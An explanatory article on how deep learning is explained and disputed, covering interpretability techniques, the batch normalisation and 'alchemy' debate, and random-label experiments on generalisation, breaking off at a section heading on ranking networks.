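# Scientific standards for explaining deep learning: how they are set and disputed

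## What there is to explain in a trained network

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It underlies current systems for translation, image recognition, protein-structure prediction and conversation. Engineers can write down the whole procedure that produces such a system, but nobody wrote the resulting program, and in most cases nobody can explain how it works.

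Researchers have tried to close that gap for decades, and they disagree about what would close it. They came to the subject from mathematics, physics, neuroscience and computer science with different ideas of evidence, so some are satisfied by a proof when others still want an experiment.

### A function and a rule for adjusting it

A neural network is a mathematical function, $f(x;\theta)$. The input $x$ is a list of numbers that encodes, for example, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. The parameters $\theta$ are also numbers, most of them called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The network passes the input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Before training, the weights are random,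 so the output is useless.

Training needs a dataset of inputs paired with desired outputs, and a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, a single number for how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the rule in one line:

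$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets their size. For example, suppose a network has one parameter, $f(x;\theta)=\theta x$, and a single training example in which the input 2 should give 6. The squared-error loss is $(2\theta-6)^2$ and its gradient is $8\theta-24$. From $\theta=1$, with a learning rate of 0.05, the gradient is −16 and the first step moves $\theta$ to 1.8. The next two steps give 2.28 and 2.568, and the sequence converges to 3, the value that fits the example. In practice, training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

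Anyone who trains a network can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. Few sciences have such access to what they study. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is "not opacity, but complexity". With one parameter, a reader can follow each step of training. With billions, the change to each weight depends on the current values of the others and on training data that no one has found a simple way to describe.

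The problem shows up even in networks small enough to study in full. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a network that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total went past 12. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers using waves of different frequencies. Neel Nanda and colleagues, who analyzed the network in 2023, could read every weight but understood the method only in retrospect.

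*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the features networks learn to detect in their inputs. In other sciences, the parts of an abstraction have well-defined meanings, but in a network they often do not. The paper also suggests that the gap has lasted because more data and computation are often enough to improve deep learning's performance, whereas improvement used to require a better algorithm, and therefore expertise and understanding.

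Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. The reference to mechanisms matters because anyone can predict a network's outputs perfectly by running it, without learning how it works.

### Training, generalisation and computation

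People who ask how deep learning works may want any of three things explained. One is why training succeeds at all. The loss of a real network is non-convex. Plotted over the parameters, it looks more like a mountain range than a bowl, so a procedure that only goes downhill could end in a poor valley. In practice, it routinely reaches a good one.

Generalisation means good performance on data the network did not see in training. Large networks have enough parameters to fit their training examples in countless ways, most of which would fail on a new example, just as infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points but differ between them. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019), a review from a mathematical perspective, asks why having so many parameters does not increase error on new data, even when training places no explicit constraint on the network. Theorists also traditionally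 ask what a network could represent if someone chose its weights perfectly. The review outlines an answer to this second question. Both shallow and deep networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, but the number of parameters required grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. This result shows that good weights exist but does not explain how training finds them.

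Another thing to explain is what the trained network computes. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them up. Such a model may have a low loss and do well on new photographs of the same kind, but neither result would show that it relies on fingers.

Mathematical theorists have mostly studied training and generalisation, and they traditionally expect a theorem as evidence. A theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows how much those assumptions can exclude. One family of proofs covers very wide networks whose internal representations hardly change during training. These proofs may explain why gradient descent converges in such networks, but not how networks form new representations, as most practical networks do. Bounds on generalisation error can also be valid but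 too loose to be informative. Zhao therefore labels statements by their standing, to distinguish theorems from proof sketches, empirical laws and research programmes.

Experimentalists study trained networks roughly as biologists study specimens, by varying one ingredient, holding the rest fixed and measuring the result. They look for deep learning phenomena, which are regular and surprising behaviours that they can isolate and study by experiment. Scaling laws, for example, describe how the loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation. Simon and colleagues, who propose a "learning mechanics" (a mathematical theory of training modelled on physics), describe the whole field as moving from a mathematical study of what is possible towards an empirical science.

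Interpretability is the study of what trained networks represent and compute, and why they produce their outputs. Researchers gather evidence by inspecting networks and intervening on them. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the units of an image classifier responded to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that explains behaviour through a network's internal components and their interactions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve the term for work that both engages with the internals and makes causal claims by intervening on them. Simon and colleagues, writing as theorists, find mechanistic interpretability still largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws.

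### Inside a small language model

A language model is a network that reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). After "red green blue red green", a good model should give "blue" a high probability, because "blue" followed "green" earlier. Today's language models are built on a type of network called a transformer, and in 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues worked out how a small two-layer transformer makes this prediction. Barez and colleagues restate their explanation.

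For each word, the model computes a list of numbers, and each layer adds to it. These numbers are activations, the values a network computes internally for a given input. They change with the text, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. In the first layer, an attention head (a component that carries information from one position in the text to another) adds information about the previous word to each word's activations. The activations at "blue" then include the information that "green" came before it. In the second layer, another head, called the induction head, operates at the final "green". It draws mostly on positions whose activations show that "green" came before, in this case "blue", and raises the probability of "blue" as the next word.

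"Preceded by green" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in activation space, where each point is a possible list of activations. The further a list of activations lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to influence the model's behaviour, a condition that not every paper that discusses features checks.

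The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections that its discoverers claim produces a particular behaviour. The claim is so far only a hypothesis, but interventions can test it. An ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative value such as its average over many texts. If the hypothesis is right, ablating the previous-word head should lower the probability of "blue".

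Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another input. Suppose the model also reads "red white blue red green", where "blue" follows "white". Copy the previous-word head's output at "blue" from this run into the run on the original text, and the prediction of "blue" should fail. Copy it in the opposite direction, and the model should predict "blue" after a text that gives no grounds for it. The usual score for such a test is

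$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $S$ is the component under test, $\tilde h_S$ stands for the replacement values and $M$ is some measure of performance. If $M$ is the probability of "blue", and it stands at 0.9 in the normal run and 0.2 after the replacement, the component scores 0.7. With zeros or averages as replacement values, the same formula covers ablation.

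A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, researchers could collect activations from thousands of texts and train a probe to identify the preceding word. High accuracy would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, since activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

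### Sparse autoencoders

Two heads with clear jobs are a lucky case. A single neuron, one entry in a list of activations, often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull the features apart again. It is a small second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few units from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $h$, the encoder and the decoder compute, in the notation of Barez and colleagues,

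$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

In the simplest version $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero. The code $z$ is longer than $h$, commonly by a factor of four to eight, so that 512 activations might become 4,096 units. Training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

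which is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the entries of $z$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for sparsity. Counting the nonzero entries would be a more direct penalty, but a count stays flat under small changes and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The sum of sizes has a loophole of its own. The autoencoder could shrink every entry of $z$ and lengthen the dictionary's vectors to compensate, which lowers the penalty without switching any unit off. Designers close it by holding each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to length one.

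Each column is then a direction in activation space and a candidate feature. Researchers name the feature by looking at the texts that most activate its unit. Neither term of the loss measures whether the original network uses that direction, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still contain units that play no part in the network's behaviour.

### Hypotheses and controls

All these techniques return some result on almost any network, so a result means little without a comparison. A controlled experiment tests a hypothesis, a claim that could turn out false, by changing one thing while keeping everything else the same. For example, if the hypothesis is that the induction head depends on the previous-word head, an experiment might show that ablating the previous-word head ruins the prediction of "blue". But ablating any head might ruin it, because the model has so few parts to spare.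 Barez and colleagues recommend also ablating random components of matched size. The hypothesis gains support if ablating the previous-word head does much more damage than ablating the random components.

A negative control is a test on a case where a sound method should find nothing. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised one for probes by giving the inputs random labels and training a second probe to predict them. If the second probe does nearly as well as the original, the original's accuracy may come more from the probe's own capacity than from anything in the network. A network with random weights can serve as a negative control for a whole method of explanation. A positive control is a test on a case where researchers already know the right answer, such as a network whose program they wrote themselves, and it can show that a method misses structure that is there.

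An observation falsifies a theory when the theory had ruled it out. The philosopher Karl Popper criticised adding a new hypothesis to a theory whenever a result contradicts it, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) applies his criticism to deep learning. If ablation left the prediction of "blue" intact, a defender of the circuit could reply that a backup head had taken over. That might be true, since networks often contain redundant pathways. But unless the defender says which head, and what should happen when that one is ablated too, no result could count against the hypothesis.

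### Where the results appear

Deep learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The largest, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, send each submission to several reviewers and publish the accepted papers in proceedings. They also host workshops, which usually last a day, focus on a single theme and have lighter review. Archival workshops publish their papers in proceedings, and those papers count as published. Non-archival workshops let authors show work in progress and submit it to a conference afterwards. Some conferences also take position papers, which argue for a view about the field and need not report new results.

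Much work reaches readers before peer review, or without it. Researchers post complete manuscripts, called preprints, on public servers. AI companies publish research on their own websites, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did with Elhage and colleagues' account of the two heads. Forum posts are also important, especially in interpretability. The logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, comes from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. A widely used technique may therefore never have passed peer review. Barez and colleagues mark the difference in their chart of the field's methods, with citations to formally published work in orange and citations to work without peer review in green.

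## Batch normalisation and the charge of alchemy

Batch normalisation makes deep networks faster and easier to train. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization*, along with an explanation of why it worked, and other researchers adopted both. The explanation became an example in a public quarrel over whether machine learning was a science or a kind of alchemy. It then failed a direct test in 2018, though the method is still in use.

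### The method

For each example in a training batch, a unit in a network computes one number. Batch normalisation rescales these numbers so that, over the batch, they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the unit takes the values $x_1,\dots,x_m$ on $m$ examples, the method computes

$$\hat x_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad z_i = \gamma\,\hat x_i+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the $m$ values, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training like any other parameters.

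Suppose a unit outputs 3, 9, 11 and 17 for a batch of four examples. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalised values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=1$, the unit then outputs −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. With $\gamma=5$ and $\beta=10$ it would output the original four numbers, so the layer can still represent everything it could without normalisation.

Doubling the four numbers, or adding 100 to each, does not change their normalised values. The overall scale of the weights that feed a normalised unit therefore does not affect the network's output. The drawback is that the output for one example depends on which other examples are in its batch. After training, engineers replace the batch's mean and variance with fixed averages so that each prediction depends only on its own input.

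Ioffe and Szegedy tried the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a version of Google's Inception network. The original network took 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. With batch normalisation and no other change, it took 13.3 million. A third version took only 2.1 million, but it also had seven other changes, including a learning rate five times higher. The paper's abstract uses this third version for its claim of "14 times fewer" training steps. The original network could not use the higher learning rate because its parameters grew until they overflowed.

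### Internal covariate shift

Statisticians use the term covariate shift for a change in the distribution of a learning system's inputs, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs has to work at night. Ioffe and Szegedy applied the idea to the layers inside a network. All the layers train at once, so whenever the weights in early layers change, the inputs to later layers change too, and the later layers have to keep adapting. They called this change in inputs internal covariate shift and proposed that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing it.

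Ioffe and Szegedy's direct evidence that batch normalisation reduces internal covariate shift came from a small network that classified handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 100 units each. They plotted how the inputs to one "typical" unit changed over 50,000 training steps. With batch normalisation, the inputs were steadier and the network was more accurate. The experiment showed that these two effects occurred together, but not that one caused the other. The paper also did not define a way to measure the shift.

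Ioffe and Szegedy also trained a network with sigmoid units on ImageNet. The output of these units flattens out for large inputs, and deep networks that use them are known to be hard to train. Their network reached 69.8% accuracy with batch normalisation and stayed at chance without it. They wrote that they had "verified" that the reduction in internal covariate shift made this possible, but they had varied batch normalisation and reported no measurement of shift in that network.

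Other researchers soon built on the explanation. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and offers a new method for solving it. The explanation appealed to researchers because they already knew that a network trains faster if its inputs have zero mean and unit variance, and it seemed natural that the same should hold for every layer. Each new success of batch normalisation then looked like more support, although any other explanation of the speed-up would have predicted the same successes.

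### Rahimi's talk and LeCun's reply

In December 2017 the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) gave its Test of Time award to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht for earlier work on random features, a fast approximation for a class of methods that predates deep learning. Rahimi used the acceptance speech to criticise the field, saying that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Batch normalisation was one of his examples. He asked what internal covariate shift was, what evidence there was that batch normalisation reduced it, and why reducing it should make gradient descent faster.

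Many listeners took the charge of alchemy as a demand for more theorems. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht replied that the most important part of rigour was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, whereas experiment in machine learning had come to mean beating a benchmark or trying things until they worked. They added that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, and that Rahimi had panicked on stage and left out a sentence praising batch normalisation.

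They also corrected one of their own examples. The talk had presented one network's failure after a change in rounding as a sign that gradient descent was unstable. A colleague traced the failure to an ordinary software bug, in which the new rounding changed one optimiser setting from 0.999 to 1 and caused divisions by zero.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the talk's attitude was dangerous. Machine learning researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge,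 even though the networks worked. LeCun compared preferring methods because one can prove things about them to looking for lost keys under a street light.

*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post that welcomed parts of both statements, argued that LeCun had rebutted points Rahimi did not make. That seems right. LeCun's examples show that engineers can use a method before anyone understands it, and Rahimi and Recht agreed, asking for "more effort in justification, not less invention". LeCun's history of neural networks is a good argument against requiring a proof before a method may be used, but not against experiments. Besides, batch normalisation already had a theory. Nobody had properly tested it, yet researchers were already designing new methods around it.

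### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and two colleagues at MIT ran such an experiment the following year and reported it in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They cited the award talk and thanked both speakers for comments on a draft. They wrote that internal covariate shift was still the most widely accepted explanation, but that there was little concrete evidence for it.

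They trained VGG, a standard image network, with and without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Batch normalisation made training much faster and raised test accuracy from 80% to 83%. But when they plotted the inputs to units during training, the mean and variance of those inputs were only marginally steadier in the normalised network.

They then deliberately put the shift back by stretching and displacing every unit's values immediately after each normalisation layer, using new random amounts at every training step. The displacement could reach about half a standard deviation in either direction, and the stretch about 25%. The normalised values −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 might become −1.28, 0.16, 0.64 and 2.08 at one step (a stretch of 1.2 and a displacement of 0.4) and −1.7, −0.5, −0.1 and 1.1 at the next. If batch normalisation works by keeping inputs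 stable, this noise should have destroyed most of the benefit.

The noisy network trained nearly as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the one without it, although its inputs were less stable than those of either other network.

A defender of the original explanation could reply that the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a broader definition of the shift. At each step, gradient descent computes a layer's update as if the other layers were fixed, although they change in the same step. The researchers compared a layer's gradient before the earlier layers were updated, $G$, with its gradient afterwards, $G'$, and took the size of the difference, $\lVert G-G'\rVert$, as the amount of shift.

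A network with two weights, $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, illustrates this. Suppose both weights are 1 and the input 1 has the target 3. Under squared error, the gradient for $w_2$ is $2(w_2w_1-3)w_1=-4$. The gradient for $w_1$ is also −4, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves this earlier weight to 1.4. With $w_1$ at 1.4 and $w_2$ still at 1, the gradient for $w_2$ is −4.48, a shift of 0.48.

By this measure too, batch normalisation often increased the shift. The contrast was sharpest in a 25-layer network without nonlinear operations, where gradients barely changed in the ordinary version and were almost uncorrelated in the normalised one. The normalised version still trained far better. Ioffe and Szegedy did not propose this definition, or any other precise enough to measure, so the result cannot settle what they had in mind, but it does remove the most obvious way of defending their explanation.

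When Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to the network without batch normalisation, the network could not train at all, so shifts in layer inputs can evidently do harm. Batch normalisation may protect a network from these shifts without preventing them, perhaps because each normalisation layer rescales values that the noise has disturbed earlier in the network. The noise experiment refutes only the claim that the method works by keeping the distributions of layer inputs steady.

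### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change less over a given distance. Gradient descent overshoots if the gradient changes too much during a step. In the earlier one-parameter example, the gradient $8\theta-24$ changes by 8 for every unit change in $\theta$, so any learning rate above 0.25 moves $\theta$ further from the solution with each step. If the gradient changed half as fast, the limit would be 0.5.

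To compare real networks, the researchers stopped at each training step, moved various distances along the gradient and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the change in the gradient differed by nearly two orders of magnitude between networks with and without batch normalisation.

They also proved a result about a single layer. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs over a batch, $\hat y$ the normalised outputs and $\hat g$ the corresponding gradient once a batch normalisation layer follows the unit. Then

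$$\lVert \hat g\rVert^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2-\frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf 1,g\rangle^2-\frac{1}{m}\langle g,\hat y\rangle^2\right)$$

The two subtracted terms correspond to adding a constant to all the outputs and to stretching them about their mean. Neither operation changes the normalised values, and therefore the loss, so the gradient loses its components in those directions. The factor in front shrinks the gradient further when $\sigma$ is larger than $\gamma$, and the paper reports that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice. The theorem treats $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as constants and considers one step of training. For the weights, which training actually adjusts, it gives only a worst-case bound.

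Santurkar and colleagues also tested other ways of normalising that do not control the variance. These made the inputs shift more than in an unnormalised network, but they smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much as batch normalisation did. This is more evidence against the old explanation, and it fits the new one. However, the researchers did not test whether smoothness was the cause by roughening the loss of a normalised network to see whether training slowed, although they had run the equivalent test on stability. They found a correlation between smoother losses and faster training, much as Ioffe and Szegedy had found one between steadier inputs and faster training, but they also offered a proof and a plausible mechanism. They explained the improvement in test accuracy only with a conjecture about where training ends up.

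Researchers have offered several other accounts. At the same 2018 conference, Johan Bjorck and colleagues attributed most of the benefit to the larger learning rates that batch normalisation permits, which is compatible with the smoothness account. Jonas Kohler and colleagues proved that in some simple settings the method improves training by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, which lets an algorithm adjust the two at different speeds. The bibliography of *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020) also lists analyses of batch normalisation as a regulariser and as a Markov chain. More than one of these accounts may be right, because the method changes several things at once.

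In 2025 Ioffe and Szegedy received their own Test of Time award, from the ICML conference. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a set of notes on Ioffe's acceptance talk, reports that he reviewed later research for and against the proposed explanations for the method's success. It describes the award as deserved simply because the method had become established and had made much deeper networks possible.

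### Explanation, speculation and the source of a gain

In July 2018 Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt published *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which complained that authors often fail to separate explanation from speculation. Internal covariate shift was one of their examples. The 2015 paper presented it as a technical fact without saying how to measure the change in distribution, and later papers treated it as well known. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted speculation, since intuitions guide research long before anyone can prove them, but they wanted it labelled so that readers would know what remained to be tested.

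They also criticised papers that make several changes at once and credit the improvement to the most interesting one, when the gain may come from better tuning. Ioffe and Szegedy do fairly well on this point, because they reported results for a network with batch normalisation alone, which cut the number of training steps by more than half. It is mostly impossible to tell how much each of the seven additional changes contributed to the rest of the speed-up.

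D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek, Rahimi and Alex Wiltschko turned similar complaints into a list of recommended habits in *Winner's Curse?*, a 2018 workshop paper. If a team spends weeks tuning its own method and an afternoon tuning rival methods, its own will usually win, whichever is better, so they asked authors to tune the baselines properly and describe how. They also asked for at least one negative result and for results broken down by type of input, because an average might hide a failure. According to the news article *Google AI Expert*, they proposed that researchers delete the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its output. François Chollet of Google said in an interview quoted in *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) that people fall back on "folklore and magic spells" when they lack such habits.

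These habits would have caught only part of the problem with batch normalisation. Deleting the layer slows training, which shows that the layer matters but not why, because the deletion removes all of its effects at once. The noise experiment left the layer in place and removed only stability, so it could separate stability from the layer's other effects.

### Alchemy as a working method

Researchers have continued to discuss the charge of alchemy. The organisers of a 2022 workshop discussed it, and Zico Kolter (2024), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a keynote called *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy* at a workshop on scientific methods.

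*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* asks why deep learning in particular is called alchemy. Medicine also relies on treatments that nobody fully understands, but few people call it that. Part of the paper's answer is that researchers in other sciences can usually assign a question to a level, such as the molecule or the cell. With a network, they often cannot tell whether to look for the cause of a behaviour in single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data. Rival explanations of batch normalisation, for example, refer to the distribution of activations, the shape of the loss and the geometry of the weights.

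The paper distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (tested knowledge) and operational rigour (systems that reliably perform as required). It argues that in most engineering, reliable performance rests on prior understanding, whereas in deep learning, measuring performance takes the place of understanding. Researchers can immediately score a change on a benchmark and keep it if the score improves. By the operational standard, the case for batch normalisation was sound in 2015. Internal covariate shift fell short on the other two because the term came with no measure and its supposed role as a cause was untested, but few users of the method had any practical reason to care.

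LeCun might accept all of this and add that the theory will follow, as it did for the steam engine. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* allows that this may be enough for making systems more capable, but argues that it is not enough for alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act on the values intended for them. Alignment requires people to anticipate how a system could fail in conditions that no benchmark covers, and for that they need to know why it behaves as it does.

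Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, wants to change what counts as a contribution. An idea about how a network works should come with a "signature", a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and an experiment to look for it. The experiment should vary the factors that matter according to the idea and include negative controls, but it need not be large or set a record. Internal covariate shift had such a signature from the start, because if unstable inputs slow training, then adding instability to a normalised network should slow its training. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with a dataset from 2009 and a network design that was already public when Ioffe and Szegedy's paper appeared.

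## Random labels and the search for a measure that predicts generalisation

A network with more than a million parameters can learn from 50,000 images and still classify new ones well. The usual explanation was that something limits what such a network can learn, so it cannot simply memorise its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by giving the images random labels. Recht co-wrote the paper a year before the alchemy speech. The experiment ruled out a family of explanations and started a search for a replacement that continues today.

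### The classical account

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical treatment of generalisation, compares two error rates. The training error is the fraction of training examples that a classifier gets wrong, and the true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. Researchers can measure the training error but care about the true error, so they want to know when the gap is small.

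*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the theory with a shopper who judges mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a classifier marks off the part of the square where the good ones lie. If the shopper considers only straight boundaries, and one of them separates the good mangoes from the bad in a sample of 200, that boundary will probably work on the next mango too, because a straight line is very unlikely to fit 200 mangoes by luck. If the shopper allows boundaries of any shape, some boundary will fit any sample, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the boundary will work on the next mango.

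Capacity is the flexibility of a class of classifiers. One measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can split in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three. Lines can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but with four points there is always some split that no line can make. Uniform convergence means that, given enough examples, the training error is close to the true error for every classifier in the class at once. The central theorem of the theory is that this happens if and only if the capacity is finite. For a given number of examples, the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller.

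Rademacher complexity is another measure of capacity:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right]$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is the result of a coin flip, +1 or −1, and $h(x_i)$ is the label that classifier $h$ gives to example $i$. For each round of flips, the formula takes the score of the classifier in the class $\mathcal H$ that best matches them, and it averages these scores over many rounds. The average is about 0 for a class with a single member and 1 for a class that can match any sequence of flips, in which case the theory gives no guarantee. Rademacher complexity therefore measures how well a class can fit random labels, and Zhang and colleagues tested how well real networks can do so.

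### Training on random labels

Each network was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with random labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
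|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images, because the labels had no pattern to learn. The researchers did not adjust any training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

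For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The architecture, training algorithm and images were the same in both runs, so a quantity that ignores the labels has the same value in both and cannot explain the difference. This rules out VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability as explanations. Uniform stability measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when a single training example is replaced.

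The theorems are still true. A low-capacity class does generalise, but these networks do not form one, so the theorems cannot explain why the networks generalise.

Another common explanation for generalisation was regularisation, the use of techniques such as weight decay to discourage overfitting. With weight decay and data augmentation, the small Inception network's test accuracy was 89.05%, only about three points higher than without them. On ImageNet, a network trained with regularisers still fitted about 90% of the random labels. Regularisation therefore helps, but it is neither necessary for good generalisation nor enough to ensure it. AlexNet with weight decay was the one exception, as it failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

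Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, but their test error rose gradually with the share of random labels and reached the chance level of 90% only when all were random. The networks evidently learned the real pattern while memorising the random labels.

### Flat and sharp minima

The experiment did not rule out measures that depend on the trained weights, since training on random labels produces different weights. Researchers proposed dozens of these complexity measures. Each is a number computed without test data that should be higher when the generalisation gap is larger. Some measure the size of the weights. Others use the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

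A third candidate was sharpness. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, which may lie in a wide basin or a narrow ravine. In a wide basin, small changes to the weights hardly matter, so a few digits per weight are enough to describe the network. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that such simple descriptions should go with good generalisation. In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, define sharpness, in a slight variant of Keskar's version, as proportional to

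$$\frac{\max_{\theta'\in B(\epsilon,\theta)}\big(\mathcal L(\theta')-\mathcal L(\theta)\big)}{1+\mathcal L(\theta)}$$

where $B(\epsilon,\theta)$ contains all parameter settings within a distance $\epsilon$ of the minimum $\theta$. The numerator is the largest rise in the loss that such a small change can cause.

Dinh and colleagues then showed that this number can change while the network's behaviour does not. A simple case is a network with two weights, $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive weights, the squared-error loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, so the settings $(1,\,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ both give a loss of zero. They give the same output for every input, because multiplying the first weight by ten and dividing the second by ten cancels out.

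Let $\epsilon$ be 0.1. Around $(1,\,1)$, the worst change of that size raises the loss by about 0.02. Around $(10,\,0.1)$, raising the second weight to 0.2 doubles the output, and the loss rises to 1. The second minimum is nearly 50 times sharper. A factor of 1,000 instead of ten would make it sharper still, and there is no upper limit.

Measuring flatness by the volume of the basin does not help, because it makes all the minima in the example equally flat. Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 is a minimum, so they all lie in the same low-loss region, an endless band with infinite area.

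Sharpness defined this way cannot be what makes a network generalise, because anyone can change it at will without changing the network's predictions. It might still predict generalisation among the networks that training produces, because gradient descent does not usually end with such lopsided weights. Researchers can also measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, raising each weight by 10% changes the output to 1.21 at both minima, so the loss rises by the same amount at each. Researchers adopted several measures of this kind.

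### Ranking two thousand networks

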